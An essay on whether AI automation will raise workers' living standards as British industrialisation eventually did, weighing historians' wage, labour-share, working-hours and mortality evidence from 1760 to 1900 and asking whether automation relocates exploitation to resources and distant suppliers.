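# Would AI automation raise living standards as industrialisation did, and would it move exploitation from labour to resources?

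## What do the two claims say, and what would count as evidence?

Automation means having machines do work that people used to do. It changed cloth-making in Britain from the late eighteenth century, during the Industrial Revolution, and it is now reaching office work as companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to write, program and answer customers. Two claims recur when people look to the Industrial Revolution in arguing about what AI will do to workers. The living-standards claim is that machines did not cause the poverty of the Industrial Revolution and in time made workers richer, so AI should do the same. The relocation claim is that automation does not end exploitation but moves it from the worker at the machine to distant workers, land, energy and minerals.

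### Britain, about 1760 to 1860

Before the Industrial Revolution most British spinners and weavers worked by hand, at home or in small workshops. In the 1760s inventors built machines that spun cotton faster than any hand-spinner could, and in 1769 Richard Arkwright patented a water-powered spinning frame and James Watt an improved steam engine. Owners put the machines and the people who tended them in factories, at first beside fast rivers and later in steam-powered towns such as Manchester. Weaving followed as the power loom spread between 1800 and 1820. Cotton grew from about 1% of Britain's GDP in the early 1780s to at least 7% by 1813, according to an MIT summary of work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Steam spread slowly. All the engines in Britain in 1830 gave about 160,000 horsepower, roughly as much as 1,000 modern cars, according to The Economist's *The jobs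 apocalypse* (2026). The number of Britons in work rose from 4.5m in 1760 to 12m in 1860, according to the same source. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts notes that writers often end the period in the 1830s, but he also finds, in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), that the steam age only really arrived after 1830, which is a good reason to follow the story to 1860.

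### Wages, output and shares

Living standards are what people can consume, together with their health, length of life, and hours and conditions of work. The historian E.P. Thompson, whom Sarah O'Connor quotes in the Financial Times' *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, thought that some of the bitterest conflicts of the period were over things that no cost-of-living series measures, including child labour, security and independence. Still, most of the present dispute is about wages, which are only part of living standards, and much of it arises because people use the same word for different quantities.

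Money wages have to be adjusted for prices before they can be compared over time, and there are two ways to do this. The real consumption wage is money wages divided by the prices of what workers buy, and it measures their purchasing power. The real product wage is money wages divided by the prices of what the economy produces, and it measures what labour costs employers. The two would be equal if workers consumed the same goods, in the same proportions, as the economy produced. In industrial Britain they differed because factories made increasingly cheap cotton cloth and sold much of it abroad, while workers spent heavily on food. Crafts divides the same series of money wages by each set of prices and finds that the two real wages followed different paths.

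Output per worker is total production, adjusted for prices, divided by the number of people working. The labour share is the fraction of national income paid to people for their work; the rest goes to owners of capital and land. Write *w* for the money wage, *L* for the number of workers, *p* for the average price of output and *Y* for total output adjusted for prices. Then:

labour share = *wL* / *pY* = (*w*/*p*) / (*Y*/*L*)

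The labour share is the real product wage divided by output per worker. It falls whenever output per worker grows faster than the real product wage, even if both are growing.

Suppose each worker in a small country produces goods worth £100 a year and earns £60, so the labour share is 60%. Owners then install machines. Output per worker rises to £150 and the wage to £75, while the average price of everything the country makes stays the same. The real product wage has risen by 25%, but output per worker has risen by 50%, so the labour share has fallen to 50%. The owners' income per worker has nearly doubled, from £40 to £75. If the prices of the things workers buy have not changed either, they are 25% better off. But if workers spend their wages on food and rent, and these have risen by 25% while cheaper manufactured goods have kept the overall average steady, the real consumption wage is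 £75/1.25, or £60. Workers can then buy no more than before, even though employers pay more for their labour.

Technology lowers the labour share through displacement, when machines take over work people did, and raises it by creating new tasks, meaning work for people that did not exist before. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) gives engineers, telephone operators and software designers as examples of new tasks. Whether the labour share rises or falls therefore depends largely on which effect is stronger at a given time.

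### The living-standards claim as an argument

Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Machines did not cause the poverty of early industrial Britain. Other things did, such as war, bad harvests and dear food.
2. Machines later raised workers' wages, and their living standards with them.
3. AI is a machine of the same kind, so it will affect workers in the same way.
4. Therefore AI will not make workers poor, and in time it will make them richer.

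The Economist states premise 1 about as bluntly as anyone could: "The villains of the Industrial Revolution were politicians, not machines."

Premises 1 and 2 support separate conclusions. Someone could reject premise 1, hold that machines did impoverish a generation or two, and still expect AI to make workers richer eventually because of premises 2 and 3. Premise 1 adds that the transition need not hurt workers. Premise 2 contains the word "later" but no date, so a gain that takes fifty years to arrive satisfies it, even though a weaver who started work at fifteen might never have seen that gain. Two people who disagree about whether industrialisation "worked" for workers may therefore agree on every figure and differ only on how long a wait counts as success.

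The step from history to the present depends entirely on premise 3, an analogy that no amount of research on British wage records can establish.

### The relocation claim as an argument

1. A machine needs materials, energy and human work to build it and run it, and these have to come from somewhere.
2. Trade lets a machine's owners draw them from places where wages are lower and environmental rules weaker.
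3. Those places give up more labour time, land, energy or materials than they get back, even at market prices. (Ecological economists call this ecologically unequal exchange.)
4. Taking that surplus is exploitation.
5. Therefore what one worker is spared, another person or place bears.

AI enters at premise 1. A chatbot runs on chips, electricity and minerals, and on people who label data.

Hardly anyone would dispute premise 1, and premises 2 and 3 could in principle be settled by measurement. Premise 4 is a moral judgement. Exploitation ordinarily means taking unfair advantage of someone. In Marx's narrower sense, it means paying workers wages that buy goods which took fewer hours to make than the workers worked. Neither meaning applies to a river or a copper deposit without further argument.

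The conclusion also has a strong form, in which automation moves the whole burden of toil elsewhere and abolishes none of it, and a weak form, in which it moves some of the burden. If a machine saves 100 hours of weaving but needs 30 hours of mining, growing and building elsewhere, it has moved 30 hours of work and eliminated 70. If the people doing those 30 hours get a bad deal, the weak form is true and the strong form is false. Evidence of the bad deal is therefore not enough to show that automation only shifts exploitation.

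### Why neither claim settles the other

The living-standards claim is usually about workers in the country that industrialises, while the relocation claim is about the people who supply that country. Either claim can hold without the other. If British mill workers grew richer while the people who grew the cotton were exploited, both claims hold. If the mill owners kept the entire gain, leaving workers in Lancashire and cotton growers overseas worse off, only the relocation claim holds. If suppliers sold on fair terms and prospered while British wages rose, only the living-standards claim holds. Both would fail if machines made British weavers poor while suppliers did well out of the trade. So evidence for one claim, such as rising wages in Manchester or exploitation at a supplier's mine, is not evidence against the other.

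The claims do meet in two places. One is the word "workers". If it covers everyone whose labour goes into the product, wherever they live, the relocation claim becomes an objection to premise 2 of the living-standards argument, because some of those workers may not have gained. The other is growth in demand. In *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the White House's yearly economic report, the president's economic advisers explain how AI might add jobs through Jevons' paradox, named after the economist who observed in 1865 that total coal use rose when industry used coal more efficiently. Demand for labour could rise in the same way if AI makes workers much more productive, if the savings reach customers as lower prices, and if demand for the product then grows faster than the labour needed per unit falls. But the optimists' best route to more jobs would then also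 put heavier demands on mines and power stations, unless the materials and energy needed per unit fall as quickly as demand grows.

### Who makes them now

Technology optimists make the living-standards claim. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, uses it to argue against slowing AI down, and Schlott (2026) makes it in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute. Economists such as Kishtainy, and Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, accept that industrial technology eventually raised wages but warn of a long lag. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found such a lag in Britain, where wages trailed output per worker in the decades to about 1840. The Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a papal encyclical (teaching letter)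 about the hidden resources and low-paid labour behind AI, comes close to the relocation claim. Ecological critics go furthest. Hornborg (2024), in *Beyond Prometheanism*, argues that modern technology as such shifts work and environmental damage to poorer places, and the interviewee in Bianet's *Larry Lohmann* calls AI's chips and solar farms "the same old machine colonialism".

### Evidence on the living-standards claim

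Premise 1 is about what would have happened without the machines, which we can't observe. The next best evidence is whether trades that adopted machines fared worse than trades without them, and whether hardship followed the spread of machinery or followed wars, harvests and tariffs on imported grain. A national average wage isn't enough evidence by itself, because it can hold steady while one trade collapses and another booms.

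For premise 2, the main evidence is long series of wages and prices, together with records of health, lifespan and working hours. A rise in wages after the machines came is not enough. Workers in the later nineteenth century also gained legal trade unions and, in many cases, the vote, and the effects of these have to be separated from those of the machines. O'Connor doubts that wage series are the right place to look for lessons, because the data are patchy and early industrial Britain had neither legal unions nor a modern welfare state. This is a fair reason to be cautious about using the old wage figures as a forecast, but a weaker reason to ignore them, because the optimists' case also rests on them and would lose its support if they were too poor to use.

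Premise 3 needs evidence about AI itself, above all on whether it creates new tasks as well as displacing old ones. The White House advisers think past technologies ultimately brought more employment and higher earnings, but that AI could be an exception if it comes to work as independently as people do, or if it raises productivity a great deal without creating new demand for labour. They largely leave AI that can do everything a person can do out of their analysis. Looms and computers each took over some tasks and left people the rest, so they provide little evidence about full automation, in which machines can do every kind of paid work, though not always more cheaply than people.

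The Economist doubts that AI will break the pattern, but it lists signs that would show it had. GDP per person in America would grow faster than about 2.5% a year, a pace that the economist Robert Gordon found no leading economy had exceeded since 1300. Real wages would stay weak while corporate profits jumped, and many industries would shed jobs at once. The list is useful because it commits the sceptics in advance to something observable. But the wage test should cover both kinds of real wage, because a weak product wage alongside fast-growing output per worker indicates a falling labour share, while a weak consumption wage might only mean that rents went up.

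### Evidence on the relocation claim

Researchers trace supply chains and count the hours of labour, hectares of land, units of energy and tonnes of material that go into a product. They can then compare the amounts used to make a country's exports with the amounts used to make its imports. If a rich country steadily takes in more than it sends out, that supports premise 3.

The harder part is choosing what to compare the machine with. Hand-spinners also used cotton from overseas, so an unfair cotton trade is not by itself evidence that automation moved exploitation. The evidence has to show an extra burden that came with the machine, whether through coal and iron that hand-spinners never used or because cheap yarn sold in such quantities that far more people had to grow cotton. Likewise, the extra electricity used for AI is what the data centre uses minus what offices and their staff would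 have used for the same work.

It also matters what the suppliers would otherwise have been doing. A low-paid data labeller may have had only worse options, or may have lost better ones when a buyer with all the bargaining power moved in. Wage surveys and local histories can help distinguish these cases. They can't settle whether a bargain that leaves both sides better off, one of them only just, still counts as exploitation, which is a moral question.

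## How did British workers' living standards change between 1770 and 1900?

Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% and the average real wage by 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Allen took these figures from the series that most economic historians were using in 2009. They are his evidence for Engels' pause, the earlier period in which wages lagged behind output. He named it after Friedrich Engels, whose *The Condition of the Working Class in England* accused industrialists of growing rich on the misery of wage earners. The book was published in 1845, at about the time the pause was ending by Allen's dating.

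In Allen's figures, output per worker and real wages both grew slowly from 1760 to 1800, at 0.26% and 0.39% a year. From 1800 to 1830, output per worker grew by 0.63% a year and real wages did not grow at all. From 1830 to 1860, real wages grew by 0.86% a year and output per worker by 1.12%. From 1860 to 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, at 1.61% a year against 1.03%.

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey put the 46% rise in output per worker and the 12% rise in real wages at the centre of *The Technology Trap* (2019), which presents the Industrial Revolution as a warning about AI. Crafts rechecked both figures. He found that Allen's sources, combined correctly, give a 39% rise in output per worker, and newer GDP estimates give almost the same. The 12% comes from a wage index by Charles Feinstein, but Allen used his own revision of Feinstein's cost of living, which gives 18%.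 With both corrections, output per worker grew about twice as fast as wages, compared with nearly four times as fast in Frey's figures. Wages still lagged, but by much less than people usually say.

### Why the wage estimates run from 12% to 46.5%

Other historians have estimated much larger wage rises over the same sixty years. Crafts cites 46.5% from Gregory Clark and 35% from Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf. On Clark's figure, wages grew faster than output, so there was no lag.

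Clark's disagreement with Allen is mostly about prices. Clark built a new index of the prices workers paid, and Allen accepts that parts of it improve on Feinstein's but thinks other parts are worse. An index Allen made from the better parts of each was much closer to Feinstein's. Allen also reran his own analysis with Clark's index and still found a pause in wage growth, though a milder one. Clark's larger conclusion, that workers gained more than owners did, also requires national income to have grown slowly. He finds slow growth because he estimates a higher income for 1801 than earlier historians did, partly from rents in charity records. Allen objects that those rents came from new lettings. New tenants pay more than the average tenant during inflation, so using these rents overstates property income in 1801.

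Most surviving wage records give a day's pay, and historians have commonly converted this into a year's income by assuming that people worked 250 days a year in every century. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018) instead estimates yearly income from 6,800 payments to English men hired by the year between 1260 and 1850. Many of these men also got board and lodging, so Humphries and Weisdorf added the cost of a fixed basket of food, drink, clothing, fuel and rent. They then assumed that men could move between yearly and daily hiring, so that both kinds of worker earned about the same income over a year. Dividing a year's income by a day's wage then gives fewer than 150 days of work a year in the Middle Ages and well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution.

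Workers in industrialising England earned more per year than the old method implied, but partly because they worked more. Humphries and Weisdorf themselves say that any gains probably required longer working years. Their result depends on how freely men could switch between daily and yearly contracts, though the broad trend survived when they allowed day labourers to earn somewhat more than yearly workers. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either their wage data or Clark's to Feinstein's.

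Consumption data can be used to estimate living standards without a cost-of-living index for the decades when prices are disputed. *Is There Still Life in the Pessimist Case?* estimates the relation between living standards and consumption of a few key commodities from 1855 to 1900, then uses it to infer living standards back to 1790. The results are compatible with little or no improvement between 1790 and 1850, which is much nearer to Allen's finding than to Clark's. The method's main weakness is its assumption that people spent an extra shilling in 1800 the same way they did in 1880.

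### The same wages at two sets of prices

Crafts kept Allen's wage data, though he could have used a more optimistic series, and changed what he compared them with. The table below gives his figures. The first three columns are indexed to 100 in 1770, and the labour shares are percentages of national income. Allen's shares are decade averages.

| Year | Output per worker | Real consumption wage | Real product wage | Labour share (Crafts) | Labour share (Allen) |
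|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.0 | 56.5 |
| 1780 | 104.0 | 105.2 | 97.0 | 56.8 | 55.3 |
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 104.2 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 112.2 | 59.0 | 48.3 |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 139.8 | 59.2 | 49.0 |
| 1850 | 154.3 | 148.9 | 165.3 | 65.3 | 47.4 |
| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 | 167.1 | 60.2 | 44.4 |

Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose by 44%, workers' purchasing power by 27% and the cost of employing them by 40%. The last two figures use the same money wages, so the whole difference between them comes from cheap cloth and expensive food. Britain's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports, fell from 196 in 1801 to 109 in 1840 (1880 = 100). Each yard of exported cloth bought far fewer imports, so foreign customers received part of the gain from the new machines.

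Between 1770 and 1820, the consumption wage stayed fairly close to output, and both rose by less than a sixth. A gap opened in the 1820s and 1830s but had mostly closed by 1850. Crafts thinks the slow growth before 1830 matters more than the gap, which seems plausible from the table.

### Did labour's share fall?

The choice of prices matters most for the labour share, which is the product wage divided by output per worker. Anyone who knows the share in one year can therefore work out the others:

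share in year *t* = share in 1800 × (growth of the real product wage since 1800) / (growth of output per worker since 1800)

Crafts starts from 55.8% in 1800, a figure he takes from Allen. By 1840 the product wage had grown by a factor of 139.8/104.2, or 1.342, and output per worker by 143.9/113.8, or 1.265. Multiplying 55.8% by 1.342 and dividing by 1.265 gives 59.2%. For 1860 Crafts prints 60.2%. (His own index numbers give 62.1%. The other decades come out as he prints them, so this looks like a slip, and the share has risen either way.)

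Allen starts from the same 55.8% and arrives at 44.4% in 1860. He used the consumption wage because in 2009 he had no annual price index for the whole of national output. Replacing the product wage with Crafts's consumption wage in the formula lowers the 1860 figure by seven points, to about 55%. Most of the remaining gap to 44.4% comes from the older output estimates Allen used, which grow faster than the newer ones.

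Allen had anticipated part of this. He checked his result in money values, which need no price index, and found that labour's share fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. That check uses 1960s estimates of money GDP, adjusted for Feinstein's wages, while Crafts uses a reconstruction that a team under Stephen Broadberry published in 2015. The fall is still plausible to a reader who trusts the older series, but the other evidence is mostly against it. Clark's estimates have the share rising from 57.7% in 1800 to 65.1% in 1860. Humphries and Weisdorf put it just under 60% in early industrialisation, the lowest point in the six centuries they cover, and at about 65% by the end of the Industrial Revolution. In 2019 Allen used social tables, which are contemporaries' lists of how many families each class contained and what they earned, and got 56.6% for both 1798 and 1846. Crafts repeated his conclusion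 in the 2022 journal version of his paper. A roughly steady share, with a dip in the late eighteenth century, now looks more likely than a long slide. That is compatible with the lag in purchasing power, since the two depend on different prices.

In Crafts's figures, the share of national income going to owners of capital rose from 17.2% in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, while the share going to landowners as rent fell from 21.8% to 8.5%. Labour's share fell by only 0.8 of a percentage point. Capitalists' larger share therefore came almost entirely from landlords, which Crafts calls a redistribution "between vieux riche and nouveau riche". The rate of profit on capital also rose, from 9.8% to 16.9%, and Allen estimates that it passed 20% by the middle of the nineteenth century.

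These profit figures are less reliable than the wage figures because nobody measured profits directly. Both historians subtract wages and land rents from national income and call the remainder profit, so any error in those figures carries over into profit. If labour's share in 1860 was 62.1% and land rents were 8.5%, for example, the profit share was 29.4%. The remainder also includes house rents, so some of what counts as profit was money that workers paid for housing.

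Income shares after 1860 are less controversial. In Allen's series, labour's share rose back to about 60% by 1900, roughly its late eighteenth-century level, then fell in the decade before the First World War. Capital's share stayed at around 40%, and labour's gain came from land's shrinking share.

### Longer years at work

None of these measures accounts for the increase in working hours. Gallardo Albarrán (2022), in *Industrialization, health and human welfare*, estimates that England's working year rose from roughly 2,500 hours at the start of industrialisation to 3,200 by 1850, or from 48 hours a week to more than 61 when spread over all 52 weeks. Almost all of the increase came before 1800. Humphries and Weisdorf's estimate of more than 300 working days a year also suggests long hours, as does the work of Hans-Joachim Voth, who used court testimony to reconstruct how people spent their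 time and called the years from 1760 to 1830 the longest.

Hours per worker grew by about 28%, and Crafts estimates that output per worker grew by 44% between 1770 and 1840, so output per hour may have risen by only about an eighth. Allen made no adjustment for the longer working year, and says it may explain some of the productivity growth he reports. Wages are harder to correct because it isn't clear how much of the longer year the wage series already include. If they include all of it, the 27% rise in the consumption wage between 1770 and 1840 is about what a person would gain by working 28% more hours at the same hourly rate.

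It is unclear whether people chose to work more days. Humphries and Weisdorf say families may have given up leisure to buy the new goods in the shops, but may also have had more dependants to feed, or lost the land and common rights that once offered an alternative to wages. The number of days worked doesn't show whether a family worked longer to buy tea and a clock or to keep eating.

Hours fell in the second half of the nineteenth century, most noticeably in the early 1870s, when workers in many trades won a nine-hour day. The wage gains after 1860 therefore understate the improvement in living standards, whereas those before 1840 overstate it.

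### Length of life

Life expectancy did not closely follow wages. In England and Wales it rose during the early Industrial Revolution, when wages were barely moving, and Gallardo Albarrán puts the gain up to 1800 at about five years. *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (Davenport, 2020) shows that life expectancy then stopped rising in about 1820 and stayed flat until the 1870s, even though wages began to rise substantially during those decades.

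The early improvement in infant survival was greatest in towns. In the mid-eighteenth century, 300 to 400 of every 1,000 babies in London died in their first year, compared with about 180 in the country as a whole. By 1850 even Liverpool and Manchester, the most notorious Victorian cities, had infant death rates no worse than those of small market towns a century before. Davenport attributes a significant part of the improvement to the control of smallpox, first by isolation and inoculation and later by vaccination, and to changes in how mothers fed their babies; factories and wages had little to do with it.

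Historians have long disagreed about what happened in the big cities between 1820 and 1850. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy in towns of more than 100,000 people averaged only 29 to 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s. They concluded that it had collapsed in the fast-growing industrial towns, and Szreter blamed local ratepayers who would not spend money on water, drains and housing. Davenport points out that the estimate rests on little evidence. The figure for the 1830s comes only from burial records in Glasgow, and the figure for the 1840s only from life tables for Liverpool and Manchester.

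Davenport does find that death rates rose from about 1830 to about 1870, but chiefly among children aged one to four, and in rural as well as urban places. Poor sanitation in factory towns could hardly explain the rise in villages without factories. Davenport attributes much of it to a more virulent form of scarlet fever, which matches the timing. Szreter and Mooney replied that her method differed from theirs and that scarlet fever did not fit the pattern. In *Nineteenth-century mortality trends* (2021), Davenport applied their method and still found no dramatic fall in city life expectancy.

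Her case seems the stronger on geography, though the data for large towns before 1840 are too thin for anyone to be very sure. Even if she is right, ordinary families did not fare well. National life expectancy did not improve for fifty years, while the population moved into places where people died younger. By 1851 more than half of the people in England and Wales lived in settlements of 2,500 or more. Clark found that building workers in towns earned up to 25% more than farm workers, but that higher living costs, mainly rent, took away most of the advantage.

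Adult height is another measure of living standards, since it depends on how well people ate and how often they were ill as children. The measurements come largely from army recruits, and historians disagree about the eighteenth century, but most find that men born in the second quarter of the nineteenth century grew up shorter than those born just before. This is a fairly weak reason to doubt that rising wages were improving children's diet and health in the 1830s and 1840s, because the army took volunteers. When civilian jobs paid well, tall and healthy men had less reason to enlist, so the average height of recruits could fall even if the average height of Britons did not.

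### Women, children and the family budget

Humphries and Weisdorf's data cover only payments to men, and few families lived on a man's pay alone. An unskilled man's yearly income could not support two people at a "respectable" standard of living until about 1700, and it could not support an average family of two adults and three children at that level until the nineteenth century. Before then, wives and children had to bring in money or food.

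Real wage indices do not show the progress made when a family can manage on one wage and keep its children out of work. They can also miss a fall in a family's income, which could happen even as the husband's wage rose if the wife lost the hand-spinning that had paid for part of the food. If a nine-year-old's earnings made up the difference, the family's income would look unchanged. Engels complained about the hours children worked, and no wage series records those hours as a loss.

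### Adding the pieces together

Wages, health and hours moved in different directions before 1850, so some historians have tried to combine them. In *Optimism or pessimism?*, Gallardo-Albarrán and de Jong (2021) built an index of welfare in England, using standard economic theory to put income, life expectancy, working time and inequality on a single scale. The United Nations' Human Development Index leaves out working time and inequality.

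The living standards index fell by about 0.3% a year between 1760 and 1800. A five-year gain in life expectancy made up for falling real wages, but longer hours and rising inequality made the overall change negative. Between 1800 and 1850 the index rose by about 0.7% a year, mainly because wages rose, while hours and inequality stopped getting worse. Over the full ninety years it rose by about a quarter, and health contributed more to the gain than wages did. GDP per head grew by more than the index over the same period, and had risen slightly by 1800, when the index had fallen.

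The result for the years before 1800 depends on the choice of wage estimates. It uses wages that fell by almost 0.3% a year between 1760 and 1800, whereas Allen estimates that they rose by 0.39% a year. With Allen's wages, the loss would probably become a small gain. The index also leaves out schooling, pollution and factory discipline. Gallardo Albarrán suspects that including them would not change the main finding that workers' lives did not improve drastically until after 1850.

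### Where the estimates meet

No series shows the average worker's purchasing power falling between 1780 and 1840, but none shows it growing quickly. Clark's estimate, the highest, is a rise of 46.5%, or a little over 0.6% a year, while Feinstein's is 12%, or about 0.2% a year. Allen estimates that wages grew 1.3% a year over the next sixty years, more than twice Clark's rate for the earlier period. Most of the gain in life expectancy after 1820 came from the 1870s onward, and the shorter working day also came late.

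These averages don't show the causes of the delay or some terrible cases, such as that of the handloom weavers, but they give a fair idea of what the delay meant for workers. Someone who started work at fifteen in 1800 and stopped in 1830 would have seen no rise in the average real wage in Allen's series and a rise of less than 5% in Crafts's. Someone who worked from 1860 to 1900 would have seen it rise by almost 90%.

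## Did machines cause the poverty of early industrial Britain?

Wages grew slowly during industrialisation, but that doesn't show that machines were the cause. People who say that machines did not cause the poverty of early industrial Britain may mean that the country was already poor, that wages would have been lower without machines, or that machines made nobody poor. The last claim is false, because the power loom ruined the handloom weavers. The other two are about workers as a whole.

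Britain was poor before the factories. Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that an unskilled man's yearly income could not keep an average family at a respectable standard of living until the nineteenth century. But machines could still have prolonged that poverty. Testing this requires an estimate of what wages would have been without them, which neither side had for most of the debate.

### Ashton, Hayek and Mises

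In *The Industrial Revolution* (1948), the historian T.S. Ashton argued that many of the hardships people blamed on industrialisation came from forces that, "for all we know", would have operated without it. The economics blogger DBx (2023) quotes this passage with approval and adds that life before industry was deeply poor and often lethal. One of Ashton's examples was housing. In a 1951 essay, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 4900* (2025), he explained that builders after the Napoleonic Wars had to make up for the houses not built in wartime while also housing a fast-growing population. Taxes raised their costs, and local charges on occupiers cut the rent that workers could afford, so the houses were small and flimsy for reasons that did not depend on factories.

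In *Capitalism and the Historians*, the book that contains the essay, Hayek (1954) turned this into a general defence of capitalism. The book had a political purpose, having grown out of a 1951 meeting of the Mont Pelerin Society, a group of economists, historians and philosophers who wanted to protect free societies from totalitarianism. Hayek's most interesting argument is about where the industrial working class came from. For most of history, he wrote, people without land or tools could seldom raise a family, and many died young. Machines made labour productive enough for them to live on wages alone. He concluded that the new working class was "an additional population" that would not otherwise have existed, and that capitalism had not pushed it down from a better position.

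Hayek also explained why so many people believed the opposite. Landowners were fighting manufacturers over the Corn Laws, the duties on imported grain, and it suited them to describe the factory districts as hellish. Radicals in London, who had rarely seen a factory, took their picture from the conservative press. Hayek quotes a London woman, Mrs Cooke Taylor, who visited Lancashire in about 1843 expecting starved and brutalised workers and found them better fed and clothed than many others. (His footnote concedes that the mill she saw was in a rural district and probably nicer than those in the towns.)

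Landowners had a motive to exaggerate the harm and mill owners had a motive to play it down, so this history of opinion doesn't tell us who was right. Hayek's side has held up fairly well on wages but badly on health. *Clio and Marx*, a review in The Spectator, credited Ashton with showing that workers' standard of life rose somewhat between 1790 and 1830, and most later wage series support this. Hayek also thought the statistics left little doubt that industrial growth had on the whole improved health, but life expectancy stalled for about fifty years from 1820.

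The economist Ludwig von Mises argued, in an essay published by the free-market foundation FEE, that factory wages were low but still more than paupers could earn anywhere else. He wrote that women who went into the mills had nothing to cook with at home, and that the children were already starving. He blamed this poverty on the economic order that came before capitalism.

This is a good reply to the claim that factories forced contented people out of their cottages. Allen, who is much less optimistic about wages, also rejects the idea that Parliament's enclosure of common land drove workers into industry, and points out that the poor law paid men to stay in the countryside. But Mises compares the factory with the choices people had once factories existed, when the right comparison is with a Britain that never had them. Many village households had already lost their hand-spinning work to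 machines, so some of the women who found the mill better than destitution might not have been destitute without the mills.

### War, harvests and the price of grain

The Economist argued in May 2026, in an article on fears that AI will cause mass unemployment, that employers paid workers reasonably fairly but war and tariffs on grain made food prices rise steadily and sometimes soar. It also noted that wages grew at least as fast during Engels' pause as in the previous fifty years, and that the mix of jobs hardly changed until the 1850s. ITIF adds two causes, a run of poor harvests and the debt Britain was still paying off after the Napoleonic Wars.

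The timing gives some support to the war explanation. In the wage series that Crafts uses, workers' purchasing power was 9.3% above its 1770 level in 1790 and 9.6% above it in 1810, so it barely changed during the long war with France. Peace came in 1815, but purchasing power grew by only 2.4% over the 1820s. The Corn Laws, which Parliament tightened in 1815 and repealed in 1846, might explain that slow growth, but purchasing power grew by 11% in the 1830s, when the duties were still in force.

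Another test is the gap between the real product wage and the real consumption wage, which expensive food would have widened. Measured from 1770, the product wage was 9% ahead in 1830 and 10% ahead in 1840. If tariffs had caused most of this gap, their repeal in 1846 should have closed it, but it was 11% in 1850 and still 8% in 1860. Falling prices for cotton cloth, which Britain kept exporting after repeal, explain the gap better.

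*The Economic Consequences of Sir Robert Peel* (Irwin and Chepeliev, 2020) estimates the effects of repealing the Corn Laws, using a model based on detailed figures for what each British industry bought and sold in 1841. Worse terms of trade cancelled out the gains in efficiency, leaving Britain as a whole about as well off as before. Workers and owners of capital gained slightly, while landowners lost 3% to 5% of their income. Because poorer families spent a larger share of their income on food, the bottom 90% of earners gained and the top 10% lost.

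The Corn Laws took from the poor to give to landowners, but far too little to explain decades of slow wage growth. The estimate applies to the economy of the 1840s, and Irwin and Chepeliev call the duties of 1815 very restrictive, so the laws may have cost workers more just after the war. It also leaves out wartime food prices, which the Corn Laws of 1815 did not cause. Bad harvests and war probably explain some of the worst years, but they are a less convincing explanation for slow wage growth from 1770 to the 1830s.

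### More people than the old economy could support

Britain's population grew by about 0.36% a year between 1700 and 1770 and by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820. In an economy that depends on a fixed amount of land, faster population growth should push wages down, because each extra worker has less land to work with and so adds less to output. Using evidence from earlier centuries, economic historians have estimated that the pre-industrial population could grow by a little under 0.5% a year without real wages falling.

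Crafts uses this to work out what would have happened without industrialisation. By 1820 Britain had about 35% more people than it would have had if population had grown only at the sustainable rate. The estimated elasticity of wages with respect to population was about -0.7, which means that 1% more people lowered wages by about 0.7%. Then:

fall in wages = 35% × 0.7 ≈ 25%

Real wages actually rose by 11.6%. By this estimate, workers in 1820 earned nearly 50% more than they would have in the old economy with the same number of people. The multiplication slightly overstates the gap, because an elasticity applies to small changes. Compounding over the full 35% increase gives 1.35 to the power of -0.7, or 0.81, a fall of 19%. Actual wages would then still have been nearly 40% higher than in the counterfactual.

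Crafts and Mills (2022), in *Considering the Counterfactual*, used a fuller model of England from 1570 to 1850 to estimate the sustainable rate of population growth at 0.4% a year before 1760 and 1.5% afterwards. Actual growth between 1770 and 1820 fell between these two rates, so slowly rising wages are about what one would expect. Crafts and Mills conclude that the same surge in population before the Industrial Revolution would have had a catastrophic effect on wages.

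A different method leads to much the same place. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, start from a simple equation for what employers will pay:

log wage = constant + log productivity - α × log number of workers

α measures how steeply wages fall as the workforce grows. To estimate it, they used the Black Death of 1348, which killed a large part of the population for reasons unconnected with wages. Comparing wages and population in the 1340s with those in the 1360s gives an α of 0.70. The change in productivity is then the change in wages left over after accounting for population. In 1630 England had almost the same wages and population as in 1300, so productivity had not grown in between. They estimate that it grew about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and about 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. Wages nevertheless fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 because,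 on their estimates, population growth cancelled the gain from productivity.

Their fuller model also allows land to become less important to production after 1760. In 1700, England and Wales got 84 petajoules of energy from coal and 85 from everything else, mostly draught animals, firewood and human muscle, all of which needed land for food, fodder or trees. By 1850, coal supplied 1,689 petajoules and everything else 146. Their estimates of how production changed imply that an extra 1% of people lowered wages by about 0.7% in 1760, but by only about 0.45% in 1860.

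### Where did the extra people come from?

These calculations assume the population boom would have happened without industry. But if industry caused the boom, there would have been fewer people without machines, and the calculated 25% fall would not have happened. Hayek's argument that capitalism created an additional population therefore weakens the best modern evidence for his side. He can credit machines with keeping more people alive or with protecting wages from a growing population, but he can't count the full value of both.

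Higher wages seem to have caused little of the population boom. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling people's income added only three to six percentage points per decade to population growth. The 11.6% rise in wages up to 1820 would then have added at most about one point, whereas growth per decade rose by about eight points. Smallpox control, which Davenport credits with much of the improvement in infant survival, is one cause that had little to do with factories.

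However, in their model industry affects population only through income. Jobs in mills and workshops may also have allowed young couples to marry without waiting for land, even if wages had not risen. If so, industrialisation caused some of the population growth. I wouldn't assume this effect was zero, but it would have to account for most of the boom to overturn Crafts's conclusion.

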